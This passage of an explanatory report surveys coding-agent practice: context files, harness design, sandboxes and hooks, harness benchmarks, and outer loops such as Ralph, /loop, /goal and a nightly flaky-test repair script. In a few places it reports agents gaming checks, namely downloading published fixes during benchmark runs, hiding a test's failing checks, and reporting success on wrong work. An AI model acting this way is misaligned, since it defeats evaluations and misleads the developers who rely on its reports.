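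Helper agents, often called subagents, keep exploratory work out of the main agent's window. The main agent gives the helper a narrow question, such as where a project handles logins. The helper searches in its own window, perhaps using tens of thousands of tokens, and returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The summary leaves out the dead ends, but like any summary, it also loses details that the helper judged unimportant.

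Notes usually serve one task, while a playbook collects lessons from earlier runs for use in later ones. The online guide *Context Engineering* summarises the ACE framework as a generator that produces material, a reflector that evaluates it and a curator that organises it. If a model rewrites the whole playbook after every run, old lessons can disappear, like the rules in Salle's summaries. Adding or correcting single entries leaves the others unchanged.

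Playbooks can also fill up with lessons that are too specific. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an existing harness using one to ten long practice runs. The system keeps a file of what worked, what failed and what it repeatedly refused. Before it tries a change, a filter rejects any that copy facts from the practice tasks, because those facts would raise the practice score without helping on other tasks. In one setting, the filter rejected 5 of 19 proposals. For a benchmark of questions about past agent runs, the system also learned to check each new memory against its source before storing it. Together, the changes raised accuracy on that benchmark from 64.2% to 74.2%.

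### Do project instruction files help?

The most common form of context engineering is the project instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one, and the advice to write one is almost universal. Three studies from 2026 tested the effect of these files: *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri), and the study by Lulla and colleagues already cited for the caching figure.

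| Study | Tasks | Agents | Result with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 small pull requests | Codex | Median running time down 28.64%, median output tokens down 16.58%; no test of correctness |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 438 repairs and new features | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | No significant change in success; average cost up by over 20% |
| Khatri | 17 pull requests | Claude Code, Codex | No measurable change in success |

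The first two findings are compatible because an agent can finish sooner without being right more often. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, and checked a sample of 50 outputs only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. Gloaguen and colleagues ran tests on every output.

Khatri suggests that the choice of agent may partly explain the disagreement about effort, but Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, and its average cost rose as well. The size of the tasks and the content of the files are more likely explanations. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and selected files that described the project's structure and conventions. When a change is small, finding the way around the project can be a large part of the work, so a good description may save a lot of effort.

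Other instructions add to the agent's work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a context file ran more tests, and searched and read more files. Agents also followed the instructions in the context files. When a context file mentioned uv, a Python tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task, but they almost never used it otherwise. Most context files included an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

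Khatri's data include an instruction with the opposite effect. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. Average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This was one agent on five tasks, and Codex showed no such change, so the result may be due to chance. But it illustrates how the instructions in a file can affect whether it shortens or lengthens a run.

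There is also a plausible reason why the file had no effect on success. Khatri looked at attempts that narrowly failed and found errors of skill that no fact about the project would have prevented, such as a bug in otherwise complete code. The tests in these studies also don't measure whether a change follows the project's conventions, which is often why people write the file.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend omitting model-generated context files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already cover. Good candidates include a note that the test suite is slow or a rule that nobody should touch a particular folder. If the harness reloads the file after each compaction, these instructions stay in context even if the summary omits them.

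## The harness around the model

An instruction in AGENTS.md to leave the billing folder alone works only if the model follows it. To be sure the folder stays unchanged, a developer needs software that blocks the edit, and that software is part of the harness. Researchers disagree about how much a harness contributes to an agent's results, and they don't all define the word the same way.

### What counts as a harness

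Software testers used the term "test harness" long before language models, for the scripts that run code under controlled conditions. Benchmark designers still use "harness" for the software that runs and scores agents. An agent harness, by contrast, acts while the agent is working. According to de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, software must meet four conditions to count as one:

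1. It runs a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and chooses the next step accordingly.
2. It gives the model tools that can change something outside the conversation, such as a file. Permission to read is not enough.
3. It selects what goes into the context according to the task. Cutting the oldest text when the window is full doesn't count.
4. It has at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls or a test run that decides whether the task is finished.

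Autocomplete in a code editor isn't a harness because it has no loop and changes nothing by itself. The scoring software of SWE-bench isn't one either, because it grades the agent afterwards and doesn't steer it. A harness doesn't need several agents, a particular model or a user interface.

The third condition is stricter than ordinary usage. mini-SWE-agent, a small research harness, gives the model one tool for running commands, sends the full history each time and stops when the window is full. It fails the condition, yet researchers routinely treat it as a harness. A formal definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026) has room for it. There, a harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T, that act on the current state *s* (the history, files, remaining budget and so on):

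- C(*s*) builds the context *c* for the next call, and the model responds to *c* with an action *a*.
- U(*s*, *a*) carries out the action and returns an observation and a new state.
- T(*s*) decides whether to stop.

In the run that repaired auth.ts, C combined the instruction, the test output and the two files, U ran the tests and edited the code, and T ended the run when a response contained no tool request. In mini-SWE-agent, C returns the whole history. The definition also treats an agent as one model paired with one harness, so a benchmark score always measures the two together.

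### What comes built in and what a team adds

Developers usually start from a finished product such as Claude Code or Codex, which comes with a loop, a system prompt, tools and permission settings. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes this built-in harness from the one that users build around it for their own projects. Her article *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) divides the users' harness into guides and sensors. Guides, such as project rules and reference documents, inform the agent before it acts, while sensors, such as linters, logs and review agents, check what it has done.

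The built-in part of the harness is a large piece of software. In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged the features of twelve harnesses into one specification and had 19 models each build a harness to match it. A typical attempt was about 16,000 lines of code. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53% of the 328 tests.

Fan and colleagues built a simpler harness for their study of context management, and it illustrates what most parts of a harness do. Its tools read, write, edit, list and search files, fetch web pages and run commands. The editing tool rejects changes to a file that the model hasn't read in the current session, or that has changed since the model read it. When a tool fails, the harness returns the error as text, so the run continues and the model can try something else.

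A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Without one, an agent may reach things it was not meant to have. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) had to discard their early benchmark runs because the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Blocking the network may not be enough. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some test environments still contained later versions of the project, including the fix. After they removed these, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 percentage points.

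Permissions apply to single actions. The harness in Fan's study classifies each action as allow, ask or deny. Cline, a harness that runs inside a code editor, asks a person before sensitive actions, and Codex lets the user choose how much it may do without approval. Asking is of little use when nobody is watching, so an unattended agent depends more on the sandbox and on outright denials.

Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at set points, such as before a tool call or after an edit. The model doesn't decide whether they run. A hook could check the path of every proposed edit against a list of protected folders and reject any change to the billing folder.

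Other parts of the harness give the model feedback. After each edit to a Python file, the harness in Fan's study runs a linter, which checks code for errors and style violations without running it. The harness attaches the findings to the tool result, so a misspelled name shows up before the model uses a step to run the tests. It also adds a reminder when the model repeats an identical call too many times.

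### Replacing a reminder with a rule

In *My AI Adoption Journey* (February 2026), the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto describes "harness engineering" as the habit of changing an agent's surroundings whenever it makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. The developer can add a line to AGENTS.md or write a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs only the relevant tests. Each line in the AGENTS.md file of Hashimoto's terminal program, Ghostty, responds to something an agent did wrong, and he reports that the lines almost completely solved those problems. Adding a line is therefore a reasonable first attempt.

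Some mistakes survive the reminder. Suppose agents keep adding code to the same few files until the files are too long to work with, even though AGENTS.md asks for short ones. A linter could reject any file of more than, say, 500 lines. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that enforces limits on file size with its own linters, and writes the error messages so that they tell the agent how to fix the problem. With such a rule, a run could go like this:

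1. The agent adds a function to a file, which grows to 530 lines.
2. The linter fails, with the message that the file is over the limit and that related functions should move to a new file.
3. The harness adds the message to the context, and the model requests edits that split the file.
4. The linter runs again and passes.

The line in AGENTS.md takes up space in every call, including the many where it doesn't matter, while the linter's message appears only when the agent has broken the rule. Compaction can't delete the linter's rule, because it is stored outside the context. Continuous integration can also run the same linter on the pull request, even if the agent never ran it.

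A linter can enforce only what a program can measure, though. An agent could pass by cutting the file in half at an arbitrary line, so a reader still has to judge whether the two halves make sense.

### OpenAI's million lines

Lopopolo's team applied this approach to a whole product. The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a ban on writing code by hand. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used it.

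Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure rather than to the model. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex build that. Much of what it lacked was information. The team first tried one big AGENTS.md file, but it took up context needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents and plans. Automated checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly proposes corrections.

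The team also let Codex start a separate copy of the app for each change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance data. Codex can then measure whether it has met a request such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms". Linters control which parts of the code may depend on which others.

Codex also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning them up. It then wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules. Scheduled agents now look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. People may review changes but don't have to, and agents do most of the reviewing.

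This shows that a team with such a harness can produce and run software without writing code by hand, but not that the harness was the cause. No second team built the same product without the linters or the document folder, and no one measured how long the work would have taken by hand. The team made many changes over the same five months, while it was also growing and gaining experience, so even a reliable measure of its speed wouldn't show which change helped. It also started with an empty repository, which is unusually favourable. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

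The published figures measure the volume of code, faulty or not, in lines and pull requests, and the article gives no defect rate. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that OpenAI has an interest in readers believing that AI can maintain code, and that the team's measures mostly protect the code's internal quality. She finds no explanation of how the team verified that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents reproducing a bug in the running app and checking the repair there, so her criticism goes slightly too far, but he doesn't say how often those checks were right.

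### What open-source projects add

Few public projects have anything similar. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, examined 2,853 GitHub repositories that contained configuration for coding agents in February 2026. Of these, 90.6% had a project instruction file, and often nothing else. Only 158 defined skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads when needed. Skills can include scripts for the agent to run, but 85.5% of those in the study contained only instructions. Galster and colleagues conclude that harness engineering in open source is "mostly context engineering".

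A larger count from November 2026 shows much the same pattern. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found agent configuration in 10,944 of 40,901 projects. Of the configured projects, 10,026 had instruction files and only 498, under 5%, had hooks. Skills had spread to 3,218, but the growth since the earlier count is only approximate because the two counts used different samples and detection rules.

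These counts understate the mechanical part of a harness because they cover only the files that developers write for agents. Many projects had tests, linters and continuous integration before coding agents existed, and an agent can use all of them without special configuration.

### Do harnesses differ as much as models?

Leaderboard results suggest that the choice of harness matters nearly as much as the choice of model. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of up to 19.4 points between harnesses running the same model, and one of 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scores between 33.9% and 49.6%, depending on the harness, on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. But different teams submitted these entries,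 so the harness may not be the only difference between them.

Controlled studies run every harness on the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues combined seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 coding tasks and ran each combination three times. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks and ran each combination once. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which varied the harness and the model in turn, mostly in single runs. The table gives the gap between the best and worst results in percentage points, or in score points out of 100 for *Harness-Bench*.

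| Study | Between harnesses, same model | Between models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard entries (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 19.4 | 22.8 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 | 17.8 to 33.0 |
| Harness-Bench (Yao and colleagues) | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | About 11 to 15 for five harnesses, 33 and 46 for the other two |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 | 16.8 |

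The largest gaps between harnesses come from a few poor combinations of model and harness. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, came last with all three models. Without it and a modified version of it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. In Harness-Bench, the outlier was the small model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with the OpenCode harness and 25.9 with Goose, partly because it kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line instead.

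The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can also distort a comparison. SWE-bench requires each answer as a patch, which lists the changed lines in a strict format. Zheng and colleagues first ran the harness OpenClaw with a minimal adapter, which left the model to write the patch itself. With the model GLM 5.1, it solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the scoring software couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark's own software generated the patch from those edits. The same model and harness then solved 71.2%. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% from an earlier version of the study.) A researcher who had connected one harness carefully and another carelessly could have mistaken this gap of about 50 points for a difference in quality.

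### Running the same harness twice

Single runs are also a weak basis for comparison because an agent doesn't produce the same result every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) repeated an unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart. Two equally good harnesses could therefore score 5 points apart.

Liu and Han controlled for this by running the same model on the same tasks in the same harness a second time. They counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other, then did the same for pairs of runs in different harnesses. If the harness affects which tasks an agent can solve, changing it should alter more outcomes than a rerun does.

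Liu and Han ran seven models in three everyday harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. For two Qwen models, they also checked whether each harness reliably won particular tasks. Twelve tasks separated the same two harnesses in both rounds, but the same harness won both times on only five, about what chance would produce.

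Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, which allowed more precise estimates. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code has a long system prompt and many tools and mini-SWE-agent has a single tool. For individual models, 8 of the 12 differences between two harnesses were within 5 points at 90% confidence. The set was too small to detect most differences of less than 5 points.

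The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models, show how a single run can mislead. On the larger set, its first-run scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second runs, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The second runs alone would have suggested a harness effect.

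Liu and Han did find real effects in particular combinations of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the 445 tasks than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on response length. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Of 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit helped, though not by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, in two runs each, but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. The cost of a run varied more than its success, by up to three or four times for one model.

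Harness-Bench partly supports this. It chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. Matching a harness to a model may therefore still be worthwhile when partly finished work has no value.

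Given these results, the leaderboard gaps are a poor guide for choosing between established coding harnesses. The results don't show that a model needs no harness, since even mini-SWE-agent runs the loop and executes the commands. They also provide little evidence about OpenAI's case, because Liu and Han compared built-in harnesses on existing projects, and no team had added its own linters or documents for the agent.

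### Which parts help

Comparing whole harnesses can't show which parts matter, so two studies from September 2026 added or removed parts one at a time. Fan and colleagues found that the value of each part depends on the model. A written plan that the harness keeps in view helped weaker models continue long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models succeeded about as often without the plan, but it cut their costs by reducing repeated checks after the edit. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at writing commands, while models that were good at it needed only the command line and cost less to run that way. This fits Lewis's finding that shortening old tool results helps when the context window is small and makes no difference when it is large.

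Liu and Han report something similar for a strong model. In separate tests, they removed the editing tools from Claude Code, removed the command line, and used a version from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. They cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

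Most of these tests involve repairing existing code, often with a small change. Hu and colleagues used ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program and has to write new code that behaves the same way. They started with mini-SWE-agent, added one part at a time and then combined the parts. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed from the starting 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

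| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

General-purpose helper agents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered the scores. Compression probably did harm because the task depends on many small details of the original program. The agents also stopped much earlier with compression, in Qwen's case after 62 steps instead of 104. The complete set of parts scored within about 2 points of Claude Code and OpenCode. The gains from single parts are small enough that reruns would be useful here too, but the direction was the same for both models.

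The specialised helpers ran the original program to learn its behaviour, compared its output with the new code's, and reviewed the result before submission. This mattered because an agent without them tended to run the original either far too often or hardly at all. On one program, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only 3 times before writing its version, which passed 62% of the tests. With all the added parts, the agent ran it 45 times and its version passed 75%. Hu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it shows how the gain can arise but not how large it usually is. The helpers also had a correct program to compare the new one with, which is rare in ordinary work.

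## Outer loops that prompt the agent

A harness manages one agent run. When the run ends, the developer who typed the request usually checks the result and decides what happens next. An outer loop is a system that takes over this job. It starts agent runs on a schedule, after an event or while a goal is unmet, checks each result and decides whether to start another run. Loop engineering is the design of such systems.

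### What separates it from other loops

Programmers already used "loop" for an instruction that repeats steps, such as renaming every file in a folder. This kind of loop doesn't require a model. The agent loop is the cycle of model calls and tool calls inside one run, and every harness includes it.

A scheduled prompt is easier to mistake for an outer loop because it also starts agent runs without a person. Macedo's test for an outer loop is whether the result of one run changes what the next one does. A job that summarises failed builds every morning would pass if the agent also tried to repair them, recorded its attempts, and took a different approach the next morning to the failures that remained. Starting the agent on an event instead of a timer doesn't make the job an outer loop. A developer quoted by Lulla and colleagues calls an agent that merely starts on a schedule or an event "still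 largely a workflow".

Not everyone uses the term this way. Lulla and colleagues require repeated runs, an automatic trigger and a stop condition that a machine can check, but treat memory between runs as a mark of good design rather than a requirement. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, use "loop engineering" for the agent's inner cycle of planning, acting and observing.

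### From a one-line script to built-in commands

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, according to Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, it is one line of shell code:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The first part means "repeat forever", and the rest passes a file of instructions to Claude Code. Whenever a run ends, the shell starts another with the same instructions and an empty context window. Anything the next run needs to know must therefore be in a file. Huntley used Ralph to build a programming language called CURSED, with runs that went roughly like this:

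1. The agent reads the language's specifications and a plan, which lists the missing features in order of priority.
2. It picks the most important item and searches the code in case that feature already exists.
3. It writes the feature and runs the tests for that part of the code.
4. If the tests pass, it updates the plan and commits the change.

The instructions stay the same, but the plan and the code have changed by the time the next run reads them, so Ralph passes Macedo's test. Limiting each run to one item keeps its context short.

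But the single line has no stop condition, and the agent runs the tests only because the prompt includes that instruction. Huntley supervised the loop himself. He watched the output for bad habits, and sometimes he woke up to code that no longer compiled and had to choose between discarding the work and writing new prompts to rescue it. He took a month to notice that his specification gave one keyword two conflicting definitions, which had wasted a lot of time. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* mentions "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long produces oddities such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

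Later versions moved some of these duties from the prompt into the script. In *Long-running Agents* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani describes a script that picks an unfinished task from a list, builds the prompt, calls the agent and runs the tests. It then records what happened, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and moves to the next one. The agent can't skip the final test run because the script performs it.

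Vendors soon built similar loops into their products. Lulla and colleagues date Claude Code's /loop command to March 2026, goals in Codex to April, and /goal commands in Claude Code and other harnesses to May. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) describes the Codex feature as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop.

The /loop command reruns a prompt on a timer. A developer can tell Claude Code to check a pull request every five minutes and fix any failed tests. If the developer sets no interval, the model chooses a delay of one minute to one hour after each run, based on what it has seen, and can end the loop when the task is complete. Recurring tasks stop when the session closes and, according to Anthropic, expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Routines, Anthropic's cloud-based alternative, don't need an open session, and Anthropic notes that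 they run without approval prompts.

The /goal command keeps starting runs until a condition holds. In Claude Code, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each run and judges whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, Claude Code starts another run, with the model's reason as guidance. This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises developers to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. If the condition is that all the login tests pass, the agent has to run them so that the results appear in the conversation. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) warns that the evaluator checks only whether the conversation satisfies the stated rules, and recommends a separate agent to judge the work itself.

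Codex leaves more of the decision to the agent that did the work. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the agent can mark its own goal as complete, but its instructions require it to compare the goal with test results, logs or other evidence first. Tests are a verifier, meaning a check on the work that is separate from the agent, but nothing else in this arrangement checks whether the agent has read the results correctly.

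Anthropic's *Loop engineering* classifies loops by what the developer hands over. Its "turn-based" loop is a single agent run, so only the other three are outer loops in the sense used here.

| Type | What starts it | What ends it | What the developer hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A prompt | The model judges that it has finished or needs more information | The check |
| Goal-based | A prompt | The goal is met, or the loop reaches a limit | The stop condition |
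| Time-based | A timer | The work is complete, or someone cancels it | The trigger |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule | Each task ends when its goal is met, but the routine continues | The prompt |

### The June 2026 statements

In an interview published on 2 June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said "I don't prompt Claude anymore" and described his job as writing loops. On some days he manages tens of thousands of agents at once, according to *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026). On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who wrote the open-source agent OpenClaw, told developers in a post that they should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". Lulla and colleagues report that the post had more than eight million views by mid-July.

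Osmani's *Loop Engineering*, published the same day as Steinberger's post, named the practice and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Osmani thought it might be the future of work with coding agents, but he called himself sceptical and warned about token costs and the mistakes a loop makes while no one is watching.

Cherny and Steinberger were describing their own practice, and Cherny's employer sells the tokens that loops consume. The productivity figures that circulated afterwards have similar limits. Lulla and colleagues cite a Stripe engineer's report of about 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week and a report that Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. They know of no published study or dataset that supports either number.

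### The parts of an outer loop

One of Osmani's loops begins each morning by reading the previous day's failed builds, open issues and recent changes. For each problem worth fixing, one agent drafts a repair and another reviews it. The loop then opens a pull request and sends anything it can't handle to an inbox for Osmani. A file records what the agents tried and what is still open, so the next morning's run can continue from there.

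A person, a schedule or an event can trigger an outer loop. Understanding Data's *Loop Engineering* recommends events for urgent work, such as a new error in a running product, and schedules for work that accumulates, such as outdated software libraries. People still start most loops themselves. Macedo examined the fifty designs in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and found that 78% were started by a person, 12% by a schedule and 10% by an event.

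The goal has to define what counts as finished. "Improve performance" gives the loop nothing to test. In one of OpenAI's better examples, the goal is for a checkout service to answer 95% of requests within 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while all correctness tests still pass. The loop continues if the time falls from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls to 110 but a correctness test fails. OpenAI also recommends stating which files the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should report that it is blocked.

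Agents that work in parallel can overwrite each other's changes. A worktree prevents this by giving each agent its own folder and branch, with a shared project history. It doesn't help with combining and reviewing the changes later. According to Osmani, the number of agents worth running depends on how much a person can review.

State, the record of what has happened so far, belongs on disk because each new run starts with an empty context. It can be kept in a plan, a progress file or a list of tickets. The code and its history are also state, but they rarely show which approaches failed, so a loop without notes may try the same failed fix on every run.

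A budget limits the number of runs, the tokens or the time. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget doesn't complete the goal. A loop also needs a way to detect a lack of progress. Claude Code and Codex both stop continuing automatically when the agent responds without calling any tools. That rule misses an agent that keeps running the same failing command. In one of his goals, Osmani requires every run to improve at least one measurement and ends the loop after two runs without improvement.

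Macedo recommends naming each way a loop can end: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked (something outside the loop prevents progress), stalled (attempts no longer help) or exhausted (the budget ran out). Without these names, a script may treat every ending as completion. In the Loop Library, 74% of designs name their end states, but only 32% make substantial use of persistent memory.

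A loop usually leaves something for a person unless it ends in a no-op. A successful loop may leave a pull request, while a stalled one should leave its notes and the unresolved question. Some loops also need approval before they act. Macedo found approval steps in 36% of the designs, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions. Cobus Greyling's collection of loop patterns, which Lulla and colleagues reviewed, recommends starting with a loop that only reports and letting it run unattended once its verifier has proved reliable.

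### A nightly repair of flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may check for an email before the email arrives, or change the same data as another test. Developers often just rerun the tests, which hides the fault.

*Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) describes a shell script for repairing such tests. The script runs the tests, counts the results and controls when the loop stops. Claude repairs the failures, and Codex reviews each repair. The pseudocode below adapts the idea to a nightly schedule, adding memory between nights and a rule for stalls.

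```
every night at 02:00:
    make a separate worktree of the latest code
    read the notes     # past attempts, tests waiting for a person
    runs = 0, clean = 0, tries = 0 for each test

    while runs < 20:
        run all tests except those waiting for a person
        runs = runs + 1
        if the tests could not start:   end as BLOCKED
        if all tests passed:
            clean = clean + 1
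            if clean < 3:               go back to "while"
            if no code changed:         end as NO-OP
            open a pull request;        end as SUCCESS
        clean = 0
        t = the first test that failed
        if tries[t] = 3:
            mark t as waiting for a person
            end as STALLED
        tries[t] = tries[t] + 1
        agent A tries to repair t, using the error and the notes
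        if agent B rejects the change, or it removes a test:
            undo the change
        add the attempt to the notes
    end as EXHAUSTED

after BLOCKED, STALLED or EXHAUSTED:
    send the notes and any remaining changes to a person
```

Suppose that on Monday the first test run fails because one test checks for an email before it arrives. Agent A makes the test wait for the email, and agent B accepts the change. The next three runs pass, so after four runs in total the loop opens a pull request and ends as a success. A developer still decides whether to merge the change.

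On Tuesday a test of search results fails. Agent A makes a repair, and the second run passes, but the third fails and resets the count of clean runs to zero. The fourth run fails after a second repair, and the fifth fails after a third, so the loop ends as stalled. The notes list three rejected explanations, which a developer can use as a starting point. On Wednesday the loop skips this test because of Tuesday's result.

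On Wednesday, several other tests fail intermittently. None fails often enough to count as a stall, but the loop never gets three clean runs in a row, so it ends as exhausted after the twentieth run. It doesn't open a pull request, though a person can keep any repairs that are good.

The script keeps the counters, so neither agent has to track how many runs have passed or decide whether three clean runs are enough. Zarar also gives the models as little text as possible. The full test logs stay on disk, Claude receives an extract of at most 64 kilobytes, and Codex sees only the proposed change and a checklist. In one case, Codex found that Claude had put a test's checks where the surrounding code could hide their failure.

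However, three clean runs are weak evidence of a repair. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of passing three times in a row if the runs are independent, so the loop would often accept a useless repair. Bringing that risk below 5% would require 29 passes in a row, more than the limit of twenty runs. A better version would rerun only the repaired test many times, since one test usually takes much less time than all of them.

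### How many projects run such loops

Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories in August 2026 for files that start a coding agent automatically, and for signs of regular agent activity in the project history. They then inspected the 256 repositories that matched and confirmed loops in 217, or 0.59% of the total. Events triggered most of the activity in 180 of these, usually for automatic reviews of pull requests. Another 21 ran mainly on a schedule and 15 on both. (The last one ran until its configuration broke.)

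The researchers checked whether the agents had really run, because GitHub sometimes reports success when they haven't. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a workflow for sorting bug reports, but none of the runs the researchers examined had reached the agent.

They found no committed state files, even though practitioners consider such files essential. The search covered only each project's main branch, and at least one project kept its loop's memory on another branch. Claude Code, which helped label the repositories, marked 35 of the 256 as having some form of memory between runs. Automatic reviews may not need memory, since each can start from the pull request. But if a review doesn't influence a later run, it fails Macedo's test and is closer to a prompt triggered by an event. By that stricter standard, there are probably fewer than 217 outer loops.

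Other factors make the count too low. Timers on a developer's own computer and Claude Code's /loop leave no trace in the repository. The study also excluded reviews that seemed to come from an individual's account settings, and it had no data from inside companies. The 0.59% therefore measures visible automation in open-source projects, and the share of developers who use loops could be much higher.

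### A renamed cron job?

Some experienced engineers call loop engineering "a renamed cron job", after the Unix program that has started jobs on a schedule for decades. *Loop engineering is just software engineering*, from the blog of the software vendor iii, extends the objection to the other parts of loop engineering, since message queues, stored state and circuit breakers (which cut off a failing component) have long been standard in distributed systems.

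Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, collected about 210 replies from practitioners. Lulla and colleagues report that he concluded most concrete examples were scheduled jobs or responses to events, with a more capable worker doing the task.

The reply is that an outer loop differs from an ordinary cron job in what it runs. A cron job runs a fixed program, and programmers can usually reproduce its errors. An agent may solve the same task differently each time, or report success when the work is wrong. One commenter in Orosz's discussion calls it "a fuzzy worker" that needs guardrails. In the flaky-test example, cron could start the job at 02:00, but most of the pseudocode deals with the possibility that the agent's repair is wrong.

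Both sides are partly right. The scheduling and storage are old, and engineers who know distributed systems have a head start, but judging work that varies from run to run is harder and less familiar. It remains unsettled whether the practice deserves its own name, and the name may not last. Orosz considers it nearly obsolete outside AI infrastructure now that /loop and /goal are built in, though someone still has to write the goal and choose the limits. By mid-July, Steinberger was asking whether the discussion had moved on to "graphs", meaning networks of connected loops.

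### The argument for leaving a loop unattended

A developer who works with an agent interactively spends time typing requests, reading results and asking for corrections. The promise of an unattended loop is that software can do most of this while the developer does something else. For a given kind of task, the argument depends on five premises:

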